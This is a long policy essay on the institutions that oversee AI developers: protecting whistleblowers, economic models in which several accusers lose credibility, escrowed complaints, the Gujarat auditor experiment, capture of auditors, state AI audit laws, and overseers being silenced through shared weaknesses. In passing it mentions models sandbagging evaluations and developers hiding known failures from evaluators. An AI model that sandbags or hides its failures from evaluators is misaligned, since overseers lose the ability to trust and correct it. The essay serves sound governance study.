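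An employee who uses such a system gives up some legal protection. Whistleblower laws generally require employees to show that they made a report, and they cannot prove they gave an answer designed to be deniable. A receipt would solve the problem, but a manager could then demand to see it. Employees who want to be able to sue later need an ordinary channel, which may also promise anonymity, alongside the garbled one.

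Garbling suits repeated misconduct that can wait for an inspection, such as pressure to soften findings or leave out test runs. It works poorly for an employee who believes that a model due for release next week can help someone build a weapon. That warning has to be specific and needs an immediate response, so the company can probably guess who gave it.

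## Why several accusers can be weaker than one

Garbling protects someone who reports alone. A more familiar protection is to report with others. If five people accuse the same manager, the manager can't easily punish them all, and outsiders are more likely to believe them. People often make the same argument for giving an AI developer more overseers. The strongest theoretical objection to it comes from *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), which shows that when an offender can choose how many offences to commit, extra witnesses can make accusations less believable and offences more common.

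### Two ways to add up accusations

Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a defendant committed each of two unrelated offences, and convicts only above 90 percent. Neither charge reaches the threshold. But the chance that the defendant committed neither offence is only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so the chance of at least one is 96 percent. The judge would convict a second defendant who faces a single charge with a 91 percent chance of guilt, even though that defendant is more likely to be innocent than the first.

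Criminal courts generally convict only if the evidence proves a particular offence, which can be called the specific-offence rule. Under the alternative, an at-least-one rule, a court would convict a defendant who almost certainly committed at least one offence, even if nobody can say which. Harel and Porat make the legal case for this rule in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*. Companies often follow it already when they fire someone over several complaints, none of which would have been enough alone. A board deciding whether to delay an AI model would probably follow it too.

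The calculation above takes the number of offences and the strength of the evidence as given, but in Pei and Strulovici's model, both depend on the rule.

### How an offender isolates a witness

In the model, an offender has several chances to offend, each in front of a different witness. Each witness sees whether that one offence happens, then accuses the offender or stays silent without knowing what the others will do. Nobody can check an accusation against documents or recordings. Some witnesses hold grudges and want a conviction whatever the truth, while others are loyal to the offender. Retaliation is worse after an acquittal, when the offender still has the power to carry it out.

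In the simplest version, retaliation follows only if the accusation fails. The chance of punishment in the first section's inequality is then 1 − *p*, and a witness accuses if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that accusing leads to a conviction, and *V* is how much the witness wants one, including any grudge.

With a single witness, the risk of retaliation is useful because it discourages people who have only a grudge more than people who also saw an offence. Suppose grudges follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and seeing the offence adds 1 to *V*. If *V* has to exceed 2 to make accusing worthwhile, 16 percent of witnesses who saw the offence accuse, against 2.3 percent of those who saw nothing, a ratio of 7 to 1. If *V* has to exceed 4, hardly anyone accuses, but the ratio rises to 43 to 1. Because even a small chance of a harsh punishment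 deters the offender, harsher punishment makes accusations rarer and more credible, and offences rarer.

With a second witness and the at-least-one rule, if one accusation could be enough to convict, two would make conviction certain, because the second would make the judge surer. Faced with a severe punishment, the offender would then never offend. But a judge who knew this would attribute every accusation to a grudge and acquit, which would make offending safe again. The only stable outcome is that the judge never convicts on one accusation and sometimes convicts on two.

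The offender can therefore withstand one accusation but not two. Suppose each of two witnesses makes an accusation 30 percent of the time after seeing an offence and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The chance that both accuse is 1 percent after no offence, 3 percent after one and 9 percent after two. The first offence adds 2 percentage points to the risk and the second adds 6, so an offender who finds the first barely worthwhile will stop there.

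A witness who saw the offence can work out that the other witness saw nothing, and so expects support only 10 percent of the time. If the offender commits one offence 75 percent of the time, and picks either witness equally often, a witness who saw nothing has a 60 percent chance that the other saw an offence, which raises the chance of support to 22 percent. If two accusations always lead to a conviction, *V* has to exceed nine times *C* for the witness who saw the offence, but only about 3.5 times *C* for the one who didn't.

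Witnesses who saw the offence still accuse more often than those who did not, because they want to see it punished, but the difference shrinks and the judge learns less. In the example, two accusations are three times as likely after an offence as after none. To reach 90 percent certainty, or odds of 9 to 1, the judge must start at odds of 3 to 1, which are correct only if the offender offends 75 percent of the time. If two accusations were only 1.5 times as likely after an offence, the offender would have to offend 86 percent of the time.

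Pei and Strulovici prove that as the punishment grows, the ratio falls towards 1 and the frequency of offences rises towards the judge's threshold. This assumes that everyone is tempted to offend. If most people never would, nearly everyone who is tempted does. Letting the witnesses speak in turn doesn't solve the problem, because the first still fears that the second won't follow.

### More witnesses, less information

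When the punishment is severe, a conviction requires every witness to accuse, however many there are. With five witnesses and the same rates as before, someone who saw the offence has a one in 10,000 chance that the other four, who saw nothing, will all accuse too. Someone who saw nothing is 2.4 times as likely to be joined by all the others, compared with 2.2 times when there were two witnesses. The gap widens because in a larger group, having seen nothing yourself is weaker evidence that nothing happened.

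Those rates would not stay fixed, since people adapt to the size of the group. Pei and Strulovici find that each witness accuses more often as the group grows, rather than leaving the unpleasant job to the others. False accusations rise, which weakens the evidence, and even all the reports together contain less information than a smaller group's would.

No one has tested this prediction directly. The paper cites figures showing that only 16 percent of the harassment charges filed with a US federal agency in 2017 ended in the accuser's favour. That fits the assumption that accusations often fail, but it doesn't show that adding witnesses weakens an accusation.

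### Judging each offence separately

Under the specific-offence rule, a second accusation doesn't make the first more convincing, so each one raises the chance of conviction by the same amount, for example to 20 percent after one and 40 percent after two. With the rates used above, each offence adds 4 points to the offender's risk, so the offender has no special reason to stop at one. A witness who sees an offence therefore learns nothing about what the other witness saw, and no longer has reason to expect less support. Accusations become as informative as they were with a single witness, and offences become rare when the punishment is severe.

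However, the rule can produce verdicts that look absurd. Suppose a civil court needs only more than 50 percent certainty, and a defendant is accused of two offences. The defendant has a 49.5 percent chance of having committed each one and certainly didn't commit both, so is 99 percent likely to have committed one of them. The court must let this defendant go, while it holds liable someone who is 51 percent likely to have committed a single offence. A judge or a company board will be tempted to make an exception, and if people expect exceptions, the rule's benefit disappears.

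Pei and Strulovici consider other remedies in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019). If the punishment is moderate, one accusation can sometimes be enough to impose it. Offenders then commit either both offences or none, so a witness who saw one can expect support. This reduces the number of offenders, but each does more harm, and the punishment has to be set carefully. Paying a witness who accuses alone and isn't believed would offset the retaliation, but it would encourage collusion. An organisation can also limit how many people any one manager has power over.

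Separate judging has a weaker advantage in a later version of the model. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) allows the harm from retaliation to differ between witnesses, so that a few have almost nothing to lose. When convictions are rare, these are the witnesses who accuse, and a small grudge is enough to make them do so. With the bell curve used earlier, a witness who saw the offence is then only about 2.7 times as likely to accuse as one who didn't, however severe the punishment.

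The better rule then depends on how many wrongful convictions people will accept. If at most 10 percent of convictions may be wrongful and the ratio is 2.7, judging each accusation separately leads to an average of about 1.1 offences out of a possible two, and requiring both accusations leads to 0.9. If the ratio is 10, judging them separately leads to 0.7, and requiring both still leads to 0.9. So if false accusations are common and wrongful convictions are unacceptable, requiring every witness to accuse can be better, although offences remain frequent and an innocent person is almost as likely to be convicted as a guilty one.

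The latest version, *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024), again assumes that the cost is the same for everyone, which restores the stronger result for separate judging. According to Pei (2025), the *RAND Journal of Economics* had invited the two economists to revise and resubmit it.

### Holding a complaint until another one matches it

In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the information escrow, a different way to spare people from accusing someone alone. A trusted third party keeps a complaint secret and forwards it only if someone else complains about the same person. The American nonprofit Callisto built a system like this for victims of sexual assault. Its matching feature makes a report official only if at least two victims name the same perpetrator.

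Escrow is most useful against repeat offenders. If they are rare, each victim may wrongly assume they are the only one and stay silent, and a match corrects the mistake. Escrow is less useful against someone who knows about it and harms only one person, since the victim's complaint will never match another. Keith Hiatt of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley raised a related concern that Callisto might reinforce the belief that a woman's word isn't enough without corroboration.

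Pei and Strulovici object that escrow also makes false accusations safe. Someone with a grudge can lodge a complaint and wait to see if another arrives. If *C* is zero in the bell-curve example, half of the witnesses who saw nothing accuse, compared with 84 percent of those who saw the offence. Escrow therefore catches more guilty people but also more innocent ones. Any chance of a leak also brings back the fear of retaliation, and with it the original problem.

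The figure of one half is surely too high for real life, since most people wouldn't falsely accuse a colleague over a trivial dislike. An escrow can also discourage lies by requiring a detailed signed statement, which investigators would test after a match. Still, the number of matches wouldn't show whether Callisto works, because two false complaints could in principle produce a match, and a person with only one victim never produces a match.

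The number of complaints an escrow requires before forwarding them also matters. Huey (2024) models a company that fires a manager once reports of misconduct reach a threshold, and finds that if people lose something by reporting, some thresholds make honest reporting impossible. The company generally does better by choosing at random between two thresholds than by fixing one. An escrow could do this by forwarding some complaints at random without waiting for a match, so that nobody could count on getting away with harming only one person.

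An AI company could use an escrow for complaints that a manager pressures staff to soften their findings, because a manager who does this to one person may well do it to others. An escrow would be a poor choice for a warning about a dangerous model, because the warning might sit unread until after the model's release.

### Three evaluators and one release

Suppose a developer hires three evaluators to test a new model, one for biology, one for cybersecurity and one for deception. None sees the others' work. The assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026 divide the work similarly. The developer knows of some failures and can fix or hide them. An evaluator that finds a failure objects to the release 60 percent of the time, and one that finds nothing objects 10 percent of the time, out of caution or by mistake.

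Under one rule, a regulator treats a single objection as an outlier and so delays the release only if all three object. Under the other, it investigates each objection separately and delays the release if it confirms any of them. Assume an investigation confirms 80 percent of real failures and 5 percent of mistaken objections.

| Failures the developer hides | Chance of delay if all three must object | Chance of delay if the regulator investigates each objection |
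|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 percent | 1.5 percent |
| One | 0.6 percent | 49 percent |
| Two | 3.6 percent | 73 percent |
| Three | 21.6 percent | 86 percent |

If all three must object, the developer can hide one failure with almost no risk. The table also makes this rule look better than it is, because it assumes that evaluators object equally often under both rules. Suppose an evaluator would lose $200,000 in future work if it objected and the release went ahead. If it has found the only hidden failure, there is a 1 percent chance that the other two will also object, so it would have to value a delay at $19.8 million to justify objecting. If it has found nothing but believes the developer is hiding one failure elsewhere, the chance that the other two will object is 6 percent, and it would have to value a delay at only $3.1 million.

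If the regulator investigates each objection, an evaluator with a real finding has far more reason to object than one without. For objecting to be worthwhile, the first needs to value a delay at only $50,000, while the second would need to value it at $3.8 million.

### How AI oversight differs from the model

Part of this improvement comes from the regulator's ability to check a finding, which the judge in Pei and Strulovici's model lacks. If the regulator could check nothing and delayed the release one time in three after any single objection, an evaluator would object only if a delay were worth at least about $400,000 to it, whether or not it had found a failure. That threshold is still far below $19.8 million, but this rule would discourage groundless objections less than one that includes checking. Another team can check many AI findings by rerunning a test or reading the logs, but others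 can't be checked this way. METR and Redwood couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody can rerun a conversation in which a manager asked for a softer report.

A developer may also punish an evaluator whose objection succeeds, perhaps more harshly, because the delay cost the developer money. Suppose the evaluator loses the $200,000 either way. If all three evaluators must object, the value each needs to place on a delay to make objecting worthwhile rises only from $19.8 million to $20 million. If the regulator investigates each objection, that value rises from $50,000 to $250,000. Under separate investigation, evaluators therefore need protection when they turn out to be right, not only when the regulator doesn't believe them.

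Conscience can also weaken the result. Pei and Strulovici add a benefit that witnesses get from reporting an offence they saw, whatever the verdict. With two witnesses and a 90 percent threshold, a benefit one tenth as large as the harm from retaliation barely helps, because a true accusation is still at most 1.14 times as likely as a false one. But once the benefit exceeds about 82 percent of that harm, their limit no longer applies. Some safety researchers probably feel that strongly about a catastrophic risk, though fewer would about a minor test result.

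The most important difference is that the offender in the model chooses offences one at a time and stops early to avoid a second accusation, while a developer doesn't choose most of its AI's failures. A rushed training run may cause problems in biology, cybersecurity and deception at once. An evaluator that finds one failure should then expect other evaluators to find some too, which makes objecting safer and several objections together more convincing. The model fits concealment better, because a developer does choose which known failures to disclose.

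A regulator can investigate every specific finding without waiting for a second one, and look for a common cause behind several weak findings, such as a shortened round of safety training. It should also let evaluators test some of the same things, so that a developer can't be sure only one evaluator will see a given failure.

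## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Overlapping tests are little help if the developer picked every evaluator. A company can get a favourable report without threatening anyone, by hiring an auditor known for leniency and replacing any auditor whose report it dislikes. Over time, work shifts from strict auditors to lenient ones, even if nobody lies.

If a client is worth $600,000 in future profit to an audit firm, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, the report costs the firm $180,000 on average, even if the client never mentions leaving. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A strict audit would have put both sums at risk.

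The same thing happens with much smaller sums. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of audits in many fields. In one example, car owners who could choose where to test their emissions were less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car. The paper also describes two makers of AI hiring tools that commissioned audits of their own products. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue controlled the publicity for its audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

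### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different terms make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

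Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

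For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. The test covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, and the other 240 carried on as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew what share would be repeated but not which readings. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat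 readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29 percent of the audit readings put a plant within the legal limit when it was actually above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a suspiciously clean result would have attracted attention. The new system cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 percent.

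Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully at the plants where they worked under the new terms than at their other plants, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The worst polluters made most of the cuts, which is consistent with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The new terms did not get more plants to take part, though. In both groups, roughly 30 percent filed no audit report in a typical year.

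### Why the parts may need each other

Every plant under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee, the re-checks or the accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus helped in the second year, but this evidence doesn't come from random variation and is weaker than the main result.

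They do give reasons to expect that the parts would work badly alone. Let *G* be what an auditor gains from a false report, *d* the chance that someone detects it, and *L* what the auditor then loses. A false report pays if

*G* > *d* × *L*

In the opening example, *G* is the $180,000 in business that the audit firm keeps by avoiding a harsh report. If the chance of detection is 2 percent, the firm must have at least $9 million to lose for honesty to be in its financial interest. Re-checking 20 percent of reports lowers that to $900,000, which is still more than many small firms are worth.

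Random assignment removes the future business from *G*, but the client can still offer a bribe, and without re-checks any bribe is enough to outweigh the auditor's expected loss. With both random assignment and re-checks, a firm with $300,000 to lose would refuse any bribe below $60,000. The fee also has to cover the cost of taking the readings, because an auditor who can't afford to take them has to make them up.

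Rotation by itself evidently wasn't enough in Gujarat, since the old system already limited plants to three years with the same auditor. A plant that has to change auditors can choose another lenient one.

The result probably carries over to AI in direction, though not in size. A second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model was sandbagging. Paying AI evaluators to match a re-check would then reward agreement, even when the evaluator who disagreed was right. Bonuses should therefore depend on whether a re-check finds that the evaluator ran the tests and reported the results accurately, not on how the evaluator interpreted them.

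Pollution also fell because the regulator could punish plants that broke a numerical limit. AI laws contain few such limits. Brundage and colleagues point out that most of these laws only require a company to have some sort of safety policy, so an honest auditor may have little to report except that the company followed its own rules.

### An oversight board, rotation and discipline

Raji and colleagues argue that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They surveyed ten kinds of third-party audit, ranging from children's toys to nursing homes. Six used private auditors, and in all six the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Regulators chose the auditors only when the auditors were public officials.

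They also propose an oversight board for auditors, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could decide whether auditors must rotate, forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit, and punish those who break the rules.

The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit to rotate, but lets the company keep the same audit firm. Raji and colleagues cite one study that found few benefits from changing partners. However, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, so a new partner's review may help.

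Rotation also loses knowledge of the client, as it would in South Africa's municipalities, and a new auditor might need weeks to become familiar with an AI company's datasets. Changing part of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge while limiting how friendly any one auditor gets with the client.

The case for discipline is stronger. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the auditors of listed companies. One study found that auditors it inspected did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom worked abroad. The two groups also differ in other ways, but Gujarat's re-checks likewise suggest that auditors do better work when someone checks it.

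### Safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, and their 2026 paper has the most detailed list of safeguards. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to observe a cooling-off period, and public registers would list financial ties. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for the terms and auditor that suit them best.

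An audit firm would also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning level is often 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. A specialist AI evaluator could hardly stay below that level because there are so few leading developers. With four equal clients, for example, it would get 25 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, which would make evaluators more vulnerable to losing a client than financial auditors are.

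The proposed AI version of the PCAOB would be a nonprofit that accredits auditors, inspects their work, and fines them or revokes their credentials. The government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than a public agency does, which would help it compete with AI developers for staff. The PCAOB itself has a mixed record. Its inspections have repeatedly found careless work and auditors who completed checklists while missing larger problems. A board can find bad audits, but the reason for them remains if clients still choose and pay their auditors.

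The paper is less definite about payment. It says that a fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. It lists insurers, industry levies, business customers and funds run by a regulator as other possible sources of money, but recommends only research, with progress by the end of 2026. It goes further for the two highest of its four levels of assurance. At the third, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to want the evidence from Gujarat as well, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

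### Which AI rules require an outside audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers to retain an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so each company hires its own auditor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies its audit duty to large frontier developers, and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires audits.

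California has instead started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

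An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to oversee auditors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have published standards and set procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. The law that passed calls for an existing agency to convene working groups on standards.

| Rule or commitment | Outside audit or evaluation required? | Who picks the auditor? |
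|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | The developer |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | No | Does not apply |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | They regulate auditors | Choice limited to registered auditors |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing | Not settled |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories' riskiest models, if they can find qualified evaluators | The developer |
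| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Voluntary | OpenAI |

Under all of these rules, the developer still chooses its auditor. Duflo and colleagues' first change in Gujarat was to take that choice away from the companies being audited. A registry can exclude incompetent or compromised auditors, but a developer can still pick the most lenient auditor listed. The Illinois law may increase the pressure on auditors to be lenient, because they will compete for companies that need an audit every year.

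A California bill called the Assure Act would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors who work inside a company see far more than those who visit, but they may also come to depend on its goodwill, so it matters even more who appoints and pays them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors embedded at an AI developer select pieces of its research, much of which AI now writes, and question the staff responsible. If nobody could explain the work without help from an AI, development on it would stop until someone could. A developer that could choose these auditors would have a strong reason to prefer ones who ask easy questions.

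### One body is easier to capture

If a central body assigns, pays and licenses every auditor, no developer can punish an auditor by hiring another. But anyone who controls that body can influence every audit.

Suppose five developers each hire their own auditor, and each auditor files a falsely favourable report 30 percent of the time, close to the rate under Gujarat's old system. On average, 1.5 of the five reports are false, but the chance that all five are false is only about 0.2 percent. Suppose instead that a central body assigns the auditors and the rate falls to 6 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that someone gains control of the body and gets every developer a favourable report. The average falls to about 0.5 false reports, but the chance that all five are false rises to about 5 percent, roughly 20 times as high.

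The central body is clearly better if the main worry is that one dangerous model will slip through. It is worse if people rely on disagreement between auditors to notice problems, because if the body is captured, no other auditor is left to dispute the interpretation it imposes with official authority.

The PCAOB has faced several of these dangers. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget each year. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the commission, but the Senate's version left the provision out. Between 2015 and 2017, board staff and former staff who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG gave the firm confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. Re-checks like the ones in Gujarat lose much of their value if auditors know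 in advance where they will happen.

A central body can also use its disciplinary powers against honest auditors. If it alone issues licences, it can end a critic's career by finding a technical breach of its rules. Individuals can also still face pressure when the audited party doesn't choose its auditor, as the threats in South Africa showed.

### Ways to limit the danger

Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing control of the board by funding it from several sources, choosing many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and giving several governments the power to appoint and remove members. A single hostile government then couldn't replace the whole board. But governments with different interests may block each other's candidates, leaving seats empty and the board unable to discipline anyone.

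Another option is to have several licensing bodies. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments would license private regulators to check that AI developers comply with the rules. The effect on the risk of capture depends on whether developers can choose which licensing body to use. Suppose there are two bodies, each with an independent 5 percent chance of capture. If a developer needs approval from only one, the chance that it can find a captured body is almost 10 percent, but if it needs approval from both, the chance that both are captured is 0.25 percent.

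An auditor should need a licence from only one of the two bodies. It would then lose the right to work only if both withdrew their licences, so one captured body couldn't remove a critic. Requiring both bodies to approve a model would cost more and slow down honest developers, so it makes most sense for the riskiest models. US states and the EU could provide something like this system without much planning if each judged audits for itself. A federal law that overrode state AI laws, as two drafts in Congress would, could leave only one body in the United States.

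Funding fixed for several years protects auditors from a legislature or developer that wants to punish them for an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit of several months, based mainly on direct evidence, might cost $1 million or more. A levy of 0.2 percent of revenue would raise $1 million a year from a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which SB 53 counts a developer as large. A law could set the rate for five years and pay the money into a fund that no single developer controls. Because this would also protect the income of lazy auditors, long-term funding needs re-checks and a way to remove people for proven misconduct.

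Random assignment from an open list limits what a captured body can do day to day. Any organisation that met published criteria could join the list, and a public lottery would match auditors to developers. The body could no longer assign auditors it favoured to important developers, although it could still try to manipulate the criteria. The lottery would have to take skills into account, since an expert in biological weapons can't audit a company's network security. It would also need to allow objections for a stated reason, such as an auditor's shares in a rival developer, without letting the developer keep rejecting auditors until it got the one it wanted.

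None of these measures helps if an honest auditor loses an argument with a compromised colleague. A right to publish dissent would let any auditor on the team explain in the final report why they disagree, with only genuine secrets removed. Readers would learn that there was a dispute even if they couldn't see all the evidence. Some dissents will be mistaken, and a developer could exploit the rule by encouraging a friendly auditor to dissent from every critical finding. Requiring dissenters to sign their names and cite evidence that another auditor can check would discourage this, though the developer would also know whom to blame.

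### A small group with the same few clients

Assigning auditors by lottery requires enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025, probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so a large share of the field depended on one government's budget.

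In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. They included METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and all eight were based in the United States or Britain. Under the forum's first standard, AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators follow the standard voluntarily, and it cannot force developers to give anyone access.

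Evaluators get most of their money from donations and AI companies, and even those that refuse company payments, like METR, still need the companies to give them access. That need is a shared weakness, meaning something that several overseers depend on and that someone could use to silence them all at once. Eight evaluators that all need permission from the same few developers provide much less protection than eight with separate sources of access. Staff can also have conflicts of interest, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for a frontier developer and still own shares in it. If the company is private, they may not be able to sell those shares quickly.

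Developers can reasonably reply that the number of auditors is small because the work is hard and the material is dangerous. An incompetent auditor may miss a danger and give the public false confidence. Each organisation with deep access is also another target for thieves. If each had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, three would have about a 6 percent chance of at least one breach between them, and 20 would have about a 33 percent chance.

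This is a good reason to limit how many organisations hold a developer's secrets at once, but a weak reason to let the developer choose them. A lottery could draw three auditors from a list of 20, and the other 17 would see none of the secrets. The three could work on monitored computers at the developer's premises, so that sensitive files never left the building. Financial auditors and companies preparing a merger already handle confidential material under similar controls.

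The skills shortage is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting specialists work under a lead auditor responsible for the whole report. They also warn that if demand for audits grows faster than the supply of good auditors, firms will cut corners. Lawmakers who copy Illinois should check how many qualified auditors exist before setting a deadline.

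In some specialties, only one or two organisations may be able to do the work, so a lottery between them would change little. The other parts of the Gujarat package could still help. If only one evaluator were qualified in biology, for example, a central fund could pay it and a government laboratory could repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests.

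## Joint audits when some auditors are corrupt or silenced

A developer that wants to suppress a finding has to corrupt or silence everyone who knows about it, so having several overseers share an audit should make its findings harder to suppress. How much harder depends on what the overseers have in common.

Suppose five overseers have found the same fault in a model, and each has a 30 percent chance of falling silent, whether because of a threat, a lost job or a lawyer's letter. If those chances are independent, all five fall silent with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. Now suppose that all five also have access contracts with the developer, and there is a 10 percent chance that it uses the contracts to stop every one of them from publishing. The chance that nobody speaks becomes

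0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.102

or 10.2 percent, more than 40 times as high. The table shows what different changes would do.

| Change | Chance that everyone falls silent |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 percent |
| Add a sixth overseer with the same kind of contract | 10.1 percent |
| Add a sixth overseer with no contract | 3.1 percent |
| Add a sixth with no contract, but a 50 percent chance of falling silent | 5.1 percent |
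| Divide the five between two unrelated contracts, each with a 10 percent chance of being used this way | 2.2 percent |
| Remove the publication control from all five contracts | 0.24 percent |

A sixth overseer with the same contract as the other five adds almost nothing, but one without that contract is useful even if they are easily pressured in other ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument about layers of technical safeguards: a less reliable layer can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails at different times from the others.

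The formula comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup systems that share a part. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to auditors who miss a fault, and find that adding auditors cannot reduce the risk below the share that comes from what they have in common. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give less information than three independent ones. The same problem could affect human auditors who use AI to read their evidence, as METR and Redwood did.

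Overseers of AI developers are likely to share several weaknesses:

- access agreements with the same developer
- a single main funder, which might be a foundation, a government or a levy that a legislature can cancel
- a single licensing body
- the courts, immigration rules and politics of one country
- evidence that the developer selected, since reviewers who think differently still go wrong together when they all read the same faulty records, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out
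- one AI model that reads the evidence for all of them
- shares in the developer, or hopes of a job there

### How AUDITOPUS pools evidence

A decentralized audit is carried out by several parties, none of which can determine, block or suppress the finding alone, so it has to work even if some of them secretly serve the developer. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this called AUDITOPUS, which checks whether an AI model treats two groups of people alike.

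The protocol measures demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a particular decision to each group. In one test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, whether online comments were toxic. It flagged 20.8 percent of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6 percent of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of −0.23. The researchers counted a model as fair if the gap was between −0.05 and 0.05.

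A single auditor rarely has the right data to measure this. A hospital has patient records and an employer has job applications, but each covers only some kinds of people, and privacy law may forbid sharing them. An auditor's own sample can also be badly misleading. For example, two auditors might test the same model on comments from different websites, one polite and one heated.

| | Comments about group A | Flagged | Comments about group B | Flagged | Gap |
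|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite website | 900 | 90 (10 percent) | 100 | 6 (6 percent) | +0.04 |
| Heated website | 100 | 60 (60 percent) | 900 | 450 (50 percent) | +0.10 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 150 (15 percent) | 1,000 | 456 (45.6 percent) | −0.31 |

Each auditor finds that the model is slightly harder on group A. When they pool their counts, they find that it flags group B three times as often as group A, because most comments about group B are on the heated website. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Averaging the two gaps would give +0.07, which has the wrong sign.

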